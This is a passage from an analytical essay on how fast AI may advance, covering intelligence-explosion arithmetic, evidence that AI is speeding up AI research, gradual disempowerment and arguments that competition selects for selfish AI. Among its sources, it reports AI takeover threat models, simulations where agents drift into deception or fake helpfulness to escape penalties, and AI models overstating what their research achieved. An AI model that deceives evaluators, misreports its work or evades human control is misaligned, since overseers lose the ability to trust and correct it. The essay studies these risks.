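*r* measures only acceleration, though people often treat it as a measure of how fast takeoff will be. If the first doubling took one month instead of 12, software with an *r* of 0.8 would become a thousand times better in about two years, even though each doubling took longer than the last. An *r* below 1 therefore rules out an explosion in software alone, but not a fast takeoff.

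Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, and better software doesn't give them more chips. Suppose that labour and experiments matter equally, so that quadrupling the labour on the same chips only doubles the effective research effort. Then *E* is proportional to the square root of *S*, and doublings speed up only if *r* is above 2. At exactly 2, they would all take 12 months. (Better software might also make experiments cheaper, which would weaken this limit.)

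The equation describes a smooth curve, so on its own it supports claims about speed but not about jumps. Acceleration can still produce jumps between tests if developers don't test more often. Suppose *r* is 2 and a company finishes and tests a new system every six months. Its software improves by a factor of 1.4 over the first six months and by a factor of 4.9 between months 30 and 36. To keep the improvement between tests to a factor of 1.4, a safety team would have to test about five times in the later period.

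### How the debate has changed since 2008

In 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky debated takeoff on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. Yudkowsky thought a single project might build an AI that improved itself until it overtook the rest of the world, perhaps in weeks or less. Hanson expected many firms to sell and copy improvements, so that none of them got far ahead. He still thought machine intelligence might lead to an economy that doubles every few weeks or months. They disagreed mainly about whether one project would gain a decisive lead.

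Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) recast the dispute as one about returns, meaning how much each gain in an AI's intelligence helps it make the next. This is essentially a question about β. As evidence, he argued that the improvements between the ancestors we share with chimpanzees and modern humans did not take longer and longer to evolve. But natural selection is so different from software research that this is weak evidence about the value of β.

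In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), Christiano replied to the case for sudden takeoff by arguing that before anyone builds an AI that is great at improving itself, someone will build one that is mediocre at it, so the feedback would start weak and visibly grow stronger. This is a good argument against a jump caused by self-improvement, but it doesn't guarantee much time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that Christiano now expects very rapid progress very soon, thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months, and wants AI companies to pause until alignment and security are much better.

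### Estimates of *r*

Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, of the research organisation Forethought, estimated *r* in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They looked mainly at how quickly developers have reduced the computing power needed for a given level of performance, and compared this with the growth in research effort. Their central estimate was about 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. They gave about a 60% chance that a software explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into one.

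Their range runs from well below 1 to well above it, which covers nearly every row of the table. The range is so wide partly because nobody has observed the situation *r* describes. Humans produced past software progress while both their numbers and their computing power were growing, so it is hard to tell how much progress either would have produced alone.

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) focuses on "research taste", meaning skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. The forecasters reason that once AI has automated coding, more coding helps less and less because an AI company doesn't have enough chips to run every experiment it could write, while better taste makes each experiment more useful. If only taste improves, each doubling of AI's speedup of software research takes 20% longer than the last in their median case. In 38% of their simulations, the doublings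 get shorter. In their previous model, made for the scenario *AI 2027*, each doubling took about 0.7 times as long as the one before.

Those two ratios correspond to an *r* of roughly 0.8 and 2, though the comparison is loose because the quantity that doubles differs slightly between the models. The same group's estimate therefore moved from one side of 1 to the other in less than a year, mostly because the group changed how it modelled research taste. Even so, Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, gave a 30% chance of getting from automated coding to superintelligence in under a year, and 60% in under three years. More chips, automated chip-making and research that needs fewer experiments could all make takeoff fast without a software explosion.

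Estimates of when AI will start to do most of the research are also sensitive to their assumptions. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a note from a nonprofit that tests AI systems, observes that the AI Futures Model has 33 parameters. Changing one of them, which controls whether longer coding tasks become easier to master, could move the date of automated coding from 2028 to 2049. The note's own model has eight parameters, which makes it easier to check, but it still relies on guesses for their values.

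### Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published that November, is the first detailed outside look at whether the feedback has begun. A small team spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the team estimated that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The team was confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

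The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on how one analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Outsiders also can't check the main evidence. METR could publish its broad conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the team found most informative, on the grounds that it might help competitors. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

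For overall progress to double, AI would have to make researchers far more than twice as productive. Cotra (2026) works through the arithmetic in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

1. AI improves through both better software and more computing power. If computing power normally supplies half of the growth and keeps its old pace, software has to improve three times as fast to double the total. If computing power supplies a third, software has to improve 2.5 times as fast.
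2. Software research needs both labour and experiments. If they matter equally, research labour has to increase by the square of the software speedup. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra uses a speedup of two to three times, which requires four to nine times the labour.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months of this, Cotra guesses that the necessary increase in labour is about tenfold.

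Anthropic staff informally report that AI multiplies their work by about 12, which fits her guess. But people are often poor judges of their own productivity, and the second step depends heavily on assuming that labour and experiments matter equally. If experiments mattered less, a smaller increase in labour would produce the same speedup.

Even if AI has doubled the pace of progress, *r* could still be below 1. Suppose AI made labour ten times as productive and then stopped getting better at research. Progress would speed up at first, then slow as ideas got harder to find. With *r* at 1, the growth rate would halve each time software doubled. The acceleration can last only if AI's contribution keeps growing. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, though Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential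 RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks.

The assessment led to large changes in forecasts. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, in even their most aggressive forecast, the chance of this happening by November 2026 was below 4%. They all now expect an AI that can replace a company's whole research staff to arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows progress. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

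Their date for automated research doesn't depend on an explosion. When they extend recent progress in a straight line, they still get the end of 2027. What happens afterwards depends much more on *r*. They have not worked out why their model was so wrong about the recent past, which is a reason to be less confident in its dates. Their biggest reason for updating was an assessment whose best evidence they could not see.

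### What AI cannot yet do in research

Results from direct tests of AI as a researcher are less impressive. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI of whether a model can invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper it has never seen. In the human technique, an AI teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The models' best result was 15% of the human technique's improvement, after experiments that used thousands of dollars of computing. The models also overstated what they had achieved.

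*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an article in the newsletter of the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, covers two trials with less clear-cut goals. The researchers gave AI agents the central question of an unpublished paper, six days, and thousands of dollars of computing power, then asked the paper's authors to grade the results. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the paper's authors rejected both results.

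*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a broader test of six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities, met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee.

These results are compatible with a doubling at Anthropic. A company can go much faster if AI writes the code and runs the experiments while people still choose what to try. In the AI Futures Model's terms, coding is nearly automated but research taste isn't. The calculations with *r* apply only once AI does nearly all the work, so the tests are good evidence that the explosion the equation describes has not begun.

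They are weaker evidence about how soon it could begin. Each covers only one or two research questions, and companies have internal models more capable than the public ones. Tests are also becoming less informative. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure even as they improve.

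### Thorstad's and Ord's objections

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), Thorstad argues that the case for an intelligence explosion is too weak to support such an extraordinary claim. One of his objections is that good ideas get harder to find. He cites the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that keeping the number of transistors on a chip doubling every two years now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

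This shows that β is above zero, but an explosion requires only that β be below 1. Doubling every two years for 40 years makes chips about a million times denser. If keeping the same growth rate after that improvement took 18 times the effort, then 1,000,000^β = 18, so β is about 0.21 and *r* is almost 5. Chips improved far faster than ideas got harder to find, so Thorstad's example does not support an *r* below 1. It also doesn't show that AI software has an *r* near 5, and chip-makers spent ever more on factories as well as researchers.

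His objection about bottlenecks is a bigger problem for anyone who predicts an explosion. If a tenth of the research process can't go any faster, the whole process can't go more than ten times as fast, however much AI speeds up the rest. Training a large model takes weeks or months on a fixed number of chips, and AIs doing research might have to wait for the result just as people do. They could run smaller experiments instead, but the results may not hold for larger systems.

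Thorstad also doubts that better hardware and software produce proportionate gains in intelligence. Chess programs, for example, have needed exponentially more computing power for steady gains in playing strength. If he is right, a thousandfold improvement in *S* might produce a thousand times as many AI researchers without making any of them much cleverer. That many competent researchers could still change the world quickly, but they are not what most people mean by superintelligence.

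The philosopher Toby Ord raises a different problem in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025). Developers increasingly get better results by letting a system do more computing each time it answers a question, which can make the best answers very expensive. If the first AI systems to match human researchers cost at least as much to run as humans cost to employ, their developer can't suddenly run millions of copies.

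How much delay this causes depends on how quickly the cost falls. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that running a model of a given quality gets about ten times cheaper every year. At that rate, an AI researcher that at first costs 100 times as much as a human would cost the same after two years and a hundredth as much after four. Ord's objection is therefore a better argument that the *first* human-level system need not cause a sudden upheaval than that takeoff will be slow. He also notes that developers could train each new system on the previous one's expensive answers, which might become a form of self-improvement.

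### A century of change in a decade

Fast progress could be dangerous even if every AI system did exactly what its users wanted. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* makes this argument about technology in general, and the argument does not require *r* to be above 1. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the world's research effort grows by less than 5% a year. The computing power available for running AI grows about 2.5 times a year, and the amount of work each unit of computing power can do grows about ten times a year. The amount of research AI could do therefore grows about 25 times a year.

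While AI does only a tiny share of research, this growth hardly affects the total. AI adds 4% to human researchers' efforts a year before it matches them, and does 25 times as much research as they do a year after. If labour and experiments matter equally, making technology advance ten times as fast takes 100 times the labour, which AI would supply about 17 months after matching humans. To keep up that pace for a decade, AI would have to supply more and more labour as ideas got harder to find.

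MacAskill and Moorhouse expect some of these trends to slow. They think the largest training runs can grow about 10,000 times larger before they run into limits such as electricity supply. They also expect much faster progress in fields where researchers can work by reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics and computer science, than in fields where experiments are slow and costly, such as particle physics and drug development. Even so, they think a century's worth of technological progress will probably happen in less than ten years.

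The danger is that people would have to deal with new weapons, or attempts by a small group to seize power, without being able to think or negotiate any faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate this with a compressed Cuban Missile Crisis. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real deliberations, later wrote that if the American officials had been forced to decide within 24 hours, they would probably have chosen a different and much riskier course. AI advisers could help, but MacAskill and Moorhouse don't expect them to remove the limits set by human brains and institutional schedules.

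AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI, makes a more extreme version of the argument in *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* (2024). People need time to make choices that are better than random. If AI speeds events up enough, people may have almost no meaningful say in what happens, and a future nobody is choosing is likely to be bad for people.

The weakest step is the inference that people have no meaningful choice if events move fast. People already control many processes that are too fast for them to follow, such as the braking systems in cars, by deciding in advance what the machine should do. An aligned AI could similarly make quick decisions on their behalf. This works less well when people don't yet know what they want or disagree about it. For example, a government can't tell its AI how to share power with machines if its citizens have never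 discussed the matter.

### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor dispute the premise that society will change so quickly. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, building useful products with them, and getting people to adopt those products. They think adoption limits how fast society changes, because people, organisations and laws change slowly, especially where mistakes can kill. They compare AI to electricity. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors, because replacing the steam engine with a motor achieved little until owners also rearranged their buildings and retrained their workers.

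If they are right, claims that depend on rapid economic change mostly fail. An AI laboratory might make ten years' worth of discoveries in one year, but hospitals, banks and courts would take decades to adopt them. The economy would change only as fast as these institutions made the changes, so they would not fall behind.

In *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), Scott Alexander and the AI Futures Project reply that this underestimates how quickly people adopt AI. Doctors and lawyers started using chatbots without waiting for their employers to redesign anything. A chatbot needs no new building, and it can explain to people how to use it. Narayanan and Kapoor can fairly answer that asking a chatbot for advice is a much smaller change than letting it run a hospital.

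A second reply is more damaging, because an intelligence explosion requires adoption only inside AI companies. These companies have staff who are unusually keen to use AI, and they don't need a regulator's approval to let it write code. Even if METR has overestimated the speedup at Anthropic, one company can evidently reorganise its research around AI within a year or two. Slow adoption elsewhere would not stop that company from building far more capable systems, although it might at first limit what those systems could do to the outside world.

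Narayanan and Kapoor's view is therefore much stronger against some claims about speed than others. For AI to replace most workers within five years, millions of cautious organisations would have to change how they operate, so that prediction depends heavily on the pace of adoption. But only one group has to adopt AI to design a new weapon with it. Slow adoption may make that threat worse, because the attacker can use the latest AI while the ministries and hospitals that have to respond are still deciding whether to buy it. Defenders would have more time if the weapon were hard to build, because AI can't speed up laboratory and factory work as much as design.

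## Testing the risks said to arise even if AI advances slowly

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose control of their civilisation through a long series of small decisions to use AI, each of which looks sensible at the time. This would not require a fast takeoff, a sudden jump or a machine that rebels. They think economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because none of them can run without people, and that AI would gradually end that dependence.

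Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. People steer large institutions on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. They also steer them without trying, because institutions need workers, soldiers, taxpayers and customers.
2. AI becomes a cheaper and better substitute for people in nearly all these roles, and competition pushes companies and governments to use it.
3. Both kinds of influence weaken, and institutions drift away from what people want.
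4. The drift in one institution makes it worse in the others.
5. Eventually people can't command resources or affect decisions, perhaps not even enough to stay alive.

In the United States, wages make up about 60% of output and consumer spending about 70%. Farmers and shippers supply coffee because people can pay for it, and people can pay mainly because they work. If AI does the work, the money now paid in wages goes elsewhere, and people may have to bid against AI companies for land and energy.

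Governments have needed educated taxpayers and human soldiers. Those soldiers might refuse to fire on a crowd, which an automated army would not do. Beliefs that destroyed the communities holding them have also tended to die out. But if AI systems can create ideas and pass them to each other, an ideology hostile to humans could spread without human believers.

The fourth step is that one institution can't simply make up for failures in another. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income. That replaces the lost wages, but it leaves citizens dependent for money on a government that no longer needs them.

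This could happen without any AI system seeking power, even if each did exactly what its owner asked. However, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of ways civilisation might fail, points out that permanent disempowerment requires both that people lose meaningful influence and that they have no realistic way to get it back. Rates of progress matter most to the second condition.

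### Slowing AI tenfold

Imagine that AI takes ten times as long to develop and spread, while human institutions keep their present pace.

| Premise | With AI ten times slower |
|---|---|
| Institutions serve people partly because they need them | Survives |
| AI becomes a cheaper substitute in nearly every role | Survives, if development continues |
| Competition punishes those who keep using people | Survives, unless rivals agree to stop |
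| Lost influence in one institution weakens people in the others | Survives |
| Regulators fall behind AI | Mostly fails |
| People have no time to learn to resist new kinds of manipulation | Mostly fails |
| AI makes decisions too fast for people to check | Survives, because slower development doesn't make a finished system think more slowly |
| People lose their power before they use it to change course | Depends on which happens first |

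Whether the loss becomes permanent depends on the last premise. Suppose AI's share of all work rises steadily from 10% to 90% over 20 years. People see the danger when the share reaches 30%, in year 5, and lose the power to change course when it reaches 50%, in year 10. A 15-year reform begun in year 5 finishes ten years too late. If AI's share rises a tenth as fast, people have 50 years between seeing the danger and losing that power, and the same reform finishes with 35 years to spare.

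The argument combines the claim that the old pressure on institutions to serve people will eventually weaken with the claim that people won't replace it with anything before then. Kulveit and colleagues are right that the first claim doesn't require a sudden advance in AI, but weaker pressure alone isn't enough for catastrophe.

Extra time helps only if people use it. A country that fears its rivals might spend all 50 years automating. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) adds that visible crises keep drawing governments' attention away from slow erosion. In the example, the slower transition moves only 0.4 percentage points of work to AI each year instead of 4, which is easier to ignore. This is a guess about politics, but the extra time probably matters more than the alarm that a faster transition would raise.

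In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that such scenarios get the politics wrong because they include plenty of feedback that makes the danger worse and none that slows it. He expects people to interpret what is happening, organise and fight back, so that the path branches or reverses. This is a fair criticism of any claim that the slide is automatic. But people who fight back can lose, and they would be more likely to lose against an automated police force, so the timing of their resistance matters as much as whether they resist at all.

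### Owners, voters and honest advisers

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an online critique, starts from the fact that humans own the capital. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners. If they do earn wages, governments can tax those wages at more than 50% and give the money to people.

Kulveit and colleagues cite England's landed aristocracy as a counterexample. It began the industrial revolution with most of the advantages and still lost power to entrepreneurs. Owning capital is little help if the growth is in other assets. If wealth under AI control grows by 8% a year and human-owned wealth by 5%, the ratio of human to AI wealth halves about every 25 years. If both growth rates were a tenth as high, it would halve about every 230 years and still tend to zero. In this example, slowing AI only delays the decline in the owners' relative wealth, but a tax or a stake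 in the faster-growing companies could prevent it by closing the gap between the growth rates.

The critic also points out that only a small fraction of people own much capital. If workers lose their wages, a few owners and officials might end up with nearly all the power. The critic considers that outcome, or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI, about ten times as likely as everyone losing power to well-aligned AI. The difference may not comfort most people much, but it changes what they would need to prevent.

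The critic doubts that the people at the top could lose control as well, because they would have truthful AI advisers to warn them and are few enough to strike a deal. On this view, handing decisions to aligned AI could even increase people's control, since the AI would pursue their interests more competently than they do.

The reply is that people may not want truthful advisers. The critic imagines a world with about 20 leading AI companies and hundreds of firms adapting their models. Customers prefer assistants that flatter them and play down distant risks, and anyone who refuses to use such assistants falls behind. The critic found this version of the argument more convincing than expected, but it requires AI that is neither hostile nor fully on our side. The critic suspects that this middle state wouldn't last, because millions of AI systems working on alignment would either solve the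 problem or turn out to be sabotaging the work. Slowing AI tenfold doesn't settle the matter, because it would delay that alignment work along with the harm.

People might also lose influence before AI replaces them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, suggests that humans will first compete with teams of humans and AI. If the human in a successful team mostly passes on the AI's judgement, the team's work may stop reflecting human values even though a person still draws the salary. Wage statistics would not show this. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes, among other measures.

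Voters can act while governments still need them. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) recommends taxing AI use before governments lose their reason to look after citizens, which is a claim about the order of events. It compares the danger to states that depend on oil revenue, and says most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is wrong about Saudi and Omani citizens. Their countries are better evidence that a government can pay its people well and still give them little say. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that having strong institutions first helps.

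### The argument from natural selection

A second argument for slow danger comes from biology. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that competition will favour AI systems that put their own spread first. Natural selection doesn't need genes. It needs three conditions:

- **Variation:** individuals differ.
- **Retention:** each new version resembles earlier ones.
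- **Differential fitness:** some variants spread more than others.

AI meets all three conditions because companies build different systems, base new ones on old ones, and copy whatever succeeds. Hendrycks calls a system "selfish" if its behavior spreads its own information at others' expense, whether or not it intends to. For example, a company might tell its AI not to get caught breaking the law, while a rival tells its AI not to break the law. The first AI has more options and will tend to make more money, so others will copy it.

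Hendrycks notes that selection depends on the number of generations, not absolute time. If AI develops at a tenth of the speed, selection should take ten times as long to reach the same result. The argument is also stronger without a sudden jump, because a single system that took over at once would have no competitors.

The three conditions show that selection will happen, but not what it will favour. People turned wolves into dogs by choosing which animals to breed, and they currently choose which AI systems to copy. Hendrycks answers that a system can also spread by merely seeming useful, or by becoming so embedded in a business that nobody dares to switch it off. He accepts that unprecedented coordination could thwart selection. The outcome he predicts is therefore eventually inevitable only if competition continues and people never gain enough control over what it favours.

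### What the models of selection show

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) provides numbers for testing the tenfold slowdown. Lo and Zhao treat one cycle of training and deployment as an AI generation, and estimate that 25 to 120 AI generations fit into a human generation. In their model, AI systems either give up some resources to help people or use all of them to copy themselves.

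Suppose helping reduces a system's copies by 5% each generation, and people support helpful and selfish systems equally. If 50 AI generations pass in one human generation, the ratio of helpful to selfish systems falls to 0.95^50, or about 8%, of its starting value. If AI advances ten times more slowly, only five AI generations pass in that time, and the ratio falls to 77%. It still reaches 8% after ten human generations.

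The result changes if people treat the two types differently. Lo and Zhao assume that failures of shared software or hardware occasionally strike all related systems at once. If people restore only the helpful ones, and AI can't restore itself, selection favours a mixture in which the helpful share is

*p*/*c*, up to a maximum of 1

where *p* is the chance of such a failure per AI generation and *c* is the cost of helping. Being helpful works like insurance. If *p* is 2% and *c* is 20%, the favoured share is 10%.

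Here a slowdown can change the result as well as the date. If each AI generation brings its own faults, *p* stays at 2%. But if the failures come from outside, such as power cuts at a steady rate per year, a generation that lasts ten times as long has an 18% chance of at least one failure, and the favoured share rises to about 91%. The benefit disappears once AI systems can restore themselves well enough without people.

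Some helpfulness from AI may not be enough to keep people safe. In one set of simulations, AI could partly restore itself, and a larger human population could do more for helpful systems. People were safe if the helpful share of AI passed 32% before AI became too numerous. They reached safety within ten human generations in 52% of 1,000 runs, which all had the same starting point but different random failures. So even in a model of slow evolution, the outcome can depend on which change happens first.

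Lo and Zhao also tried 400,000 combinations of assumptions in which AI could not restore itself. Selection favoured enough helpfulness for human survival in 2.4% of them. When people rewarded systems they judged helpful, with a bonus worth 20% of normal growth, the share rose to 36%. The results therefore depend heavily on what people reward, but the percentages are not probabilities of survival, because nobody knows the real values of the assumptions.

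Regulators could instead restrict the copying of selfish systems. Lo and Zhao give an example in which helping people reduces a system's copies by 10%, faking helpfulness reduces them by 15%, escaping human control reduces them by 20%, and evaluators misjudge one system in ten. Helpful systems make the most copies only if the penalty removes between 12% and 56% of a selfish system's copies. If the penalty is weaker, a selfish system keeps more copies by accepting it than by avoiding it. If it is stronger, systems that fake helpfulness make more copies than helpful ones, because helpful systems are sometimes penalized by mistake and successful fakes never are.

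In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, Harris (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about AI systems that design their successors while humans decide which ones get computing power. If deceiving evaluators helps a system spread, selection favours both capability and deception. Harris suggests rewarding performance on objective tasks instead of relying on human judgement, which is easier to do when a system writes mathematical proofs than when it gives advice about how to live.

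Two simulations with language models show that competition can produce the result Hendrycks fears. *Evolving Deception* (2026) had six AI agents compete for contracts in 50 scenarios and revise their strategies as they went. When nothing constrained these revisions, the agents drifted towards deception, even where honesty could have worked. In *Interactive Alignment* (2026), selfish mutants soon replaced agents that were simply altruistic towards humans. Rules for enforcing good behaviour on other agents delayed this, but the eventual collapse was steeper. Neither simulation shows that competition will have these effects when customers, courts and regulators punish deception.

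Selection may also take a very long time. Lo and Zhao simulated three cases in which people stopped restricting selfish systems. With 50 AI generations per human generation, the share of helpful systems averaged at least 87% over the first human generation, although selection was pushing it towards a long-run level between 20% and 48%. It took 600 to 2,200 AI generations, or 12 to 45 human ones, to get close to that level. At a tenth of that speed, the share would approach the same level over thousands of years, so nobody now alive would see it happen. But if a million AI generations passed in an 80-year lifetime, as Hendrycks thinks possible, the share would get close to that level in about two months at most.

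### Hanson on fear of the future

Hanson argues in *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, a 2023 post on his blog, that much of the fear of AI is really fear of the future, because our descendants would not share our values even without AI. He assumes that human cultures can vary enormously, that they have changed at roughly the pace of technology and the economy, and that this pace will rise more than fiftyfold within a century or so. If so, people now alive might have to live alongside much more powerful successors whose values they find alien.

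On this view, AI mainly makes the change come sooner. Hanson does list some ways a sudden AI takeover would differ: the successors would be machines, the change would come even faster, and a single AI would be less likely than a whole society to respect the property of people it no longer needed.

If everything slowed tenfold, values would still drift, but fewer people would live to see them become alien. Hanson imagines a decade with as much cultural change as a thousand years at present rates. Someone who lived 80 years in that world would experience 8,000 years' worth of change. At a tenth of the speed, they would experience 800 years' worth, which is still like living from the Middle Ages to today.

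There are good reasons to think AI would change more than when things happen. Human descendants would still need food, feel pain and, mostly, love their children. And as Kulveit and colleagues argue, a culture carried by machines could kill all humans and survive, which a culture that depends on living humans could not. Hanson complains that people who trust human descendants more than AI can't explain why, but these differences seem a decent reason. He is right that they guarantee nothing, since people have often killed others whose values they disliked. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears* (2023), a longer essay for Quillette, he attributes the fear partly to prejudice against metal minds and ignorance of what future AI will be like, which might explain the fear but doesn't show that it is mistaken.

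But if he is right that today's values will be lost with or without AI, what we should do depends on why losing them would be bad.

Such a change is a harm to prevent if it destroys something valuable on almost any view. Bostrom has imagined a civilisation that keeps growing after competition has eliminated consciousness, leaving nobody to enjoy it. Slowing AI would only delay this outcome, and preventing it would require lasting control over what competition rewards.

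If the problem is that living people would find themselves powerless in a world they don't recognise, delaying the change beyond their lifetimes would spare them. Slower change could also be easier on later generations. If AI and culture changed ten times more slowly, the same total change would be spread over ten times as many people (assuming a steady population), and each would live through a tenth as much of it. Total harm would stay the same if each person's harm were proportional to the change they lived through, but it would fall to a tenth if harm were proportional to the square of that change, because people adapt easily to small changes.

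Having successors with different values may not be harmful if their values are better. If people in 1700 had managed to fix their society's values forever, they would have kept slavery. Hanson suspects that most people would have voted against most of the changes that produced the modern world if they had understood what was coming. But those changes happened while societies still needed people, so they are weak evidence that change will turn out well once societies no longer need people.

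## Comparing the pace of safety work with the pace of AI capability

Most policies for reducing the dangers of AI are meant to ensure that adequate safety methods exist before anyone builds a system that needs them. In the earlier worked example, dangerous capability arrived in year 10 and safety methods in year 14, and a government could have reversed the order by speeding up safety work or slowing down capability development. To judge whether a real policy would be enough, a government would need to know how fast both are progressing. Researchers can measure capability roughly, but nobody has found a good way to measure safety.

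### Changing the order of inventions

In a 2002 paper on existential risks, Bostrom doubted that anyone could stop a feasible technology with large commercial value from being developed. He proposed influencing the order of inventions instead, by slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect people from other technologies. He called this *differential technological development*.

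Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues, including Sandberg, developed the idea in a 2022 paper on responsible innovation. They list safety technologies, which make a dangerous technology less harmful; defensive technologies, which protect people from it; and substitutes, which offer similar benefits with less risk. For AI, a safety technology might be a training method that makes a system honest. A defensive technology might be software that repairs security flaws before hackers can use AI to exploit them. A substitute might be a program that can only design medicines.

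The policy is about the order in which technologies arrive, so people can support it whether they want technology in general to go faster or slower. In the worked example, speeding everything up equally would still leave the safety methods late. But if only safety work went 50% faster, the methods would be ready in the middle of year 9. Technology as a whole would progress faster than before, and people would be safer.

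It can be hard to classify research as either safety or capability work. For example, developers taught language models to follow instructions by rewarding answers that people preferred. This was alignment research because it made the models do more of what users intended, but it also made them far more useful and helped start the current commercial race. A government that funds "safety" without checking for such effects could speed up both safety and capability without changing which comes first.

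### What the capability trends show

The best-known measure of AI capability comes from METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software. For most tasks, it estimates the task's length by averaging the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then tries each task six times, and METR fits a curve showing how the agent's chance of success falls as tasks take humans longer. The agent's *50% time horizon* is the task length at which it has a 50% chance of success.

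A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours. Agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. An agent with that horizon can't necessarily do every two-hour job, because METR's tasks are self-contained and a computer can score most of them. The human testers know no more about the background than a new employee would, so an expert who knew the project would probably finish sooner.

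When METR revised its set of tasks in January 2026, its estimate of the time horizon's doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89 (METR, 2026). The horizon grows about tenfold in a year at the old rate and about seventeenfold at the new one.

The level is much less certain. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra predicted that the best model would have a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. Less than two months later, METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). If the horizon doubles every 89 days, it takes nearly 11 months to grow from the bottom of that interval to the top. By May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

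In November 2026 METR added tasks that would take people far longer and tasks that are more open-ended. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR found that some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but that models remain weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an independent check, repeated METR's analysis without treating the human times as exact. A consistent error in those times, about as large as the differences between individual testers, could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. So we know the horizons' growth rate more accurately than their length, unless METR's testers were more skilled on the harder tasks. ErnestScribbler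 didn't have the data to check this.

Equal multiples of task length also require unequal gains in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analyzed results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though each is a tenfold increase. If the horizon keeps doubling at a steady rate beyond 30 minutes, the systems' ability may be growing faster than it used to.

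AI can also handle longer tasks in tests than in real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons estimated from test scores with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. At 80% reliability, the estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI found in its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam finds that the gap is growing, so the pace of progress on real tasks may be slower too. A constant gap would mean only that real work lags behind the tests, by about 15 months for a factor of 33. METR agrees that its tasks are much tidier than most jobs.

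Well-defined tasks could still be the relevant ones for someone worried about dangerous capability. Breaking into a computer network, unlike much office work, is well defined and has a clear test of success.

A second measure, Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, combines many benchmarks into one scale, so a model with no hard questions left on one test can still raise its index score through the others. The index rises by about 16.6 points a year for the leading models. Mowshowitz notes that the doubling of pace METR found at Anthropic also appears on the index. The two measures differ in details, but people can use either to check whether capability grew faster this year than last.

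### Why safety has no such scale

Safety researchers have many benchmarks, such as tests of whether a model tells the truth, avoids flattery or refuses to help criminals. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues asked whether these tests measure anything different from general ability.

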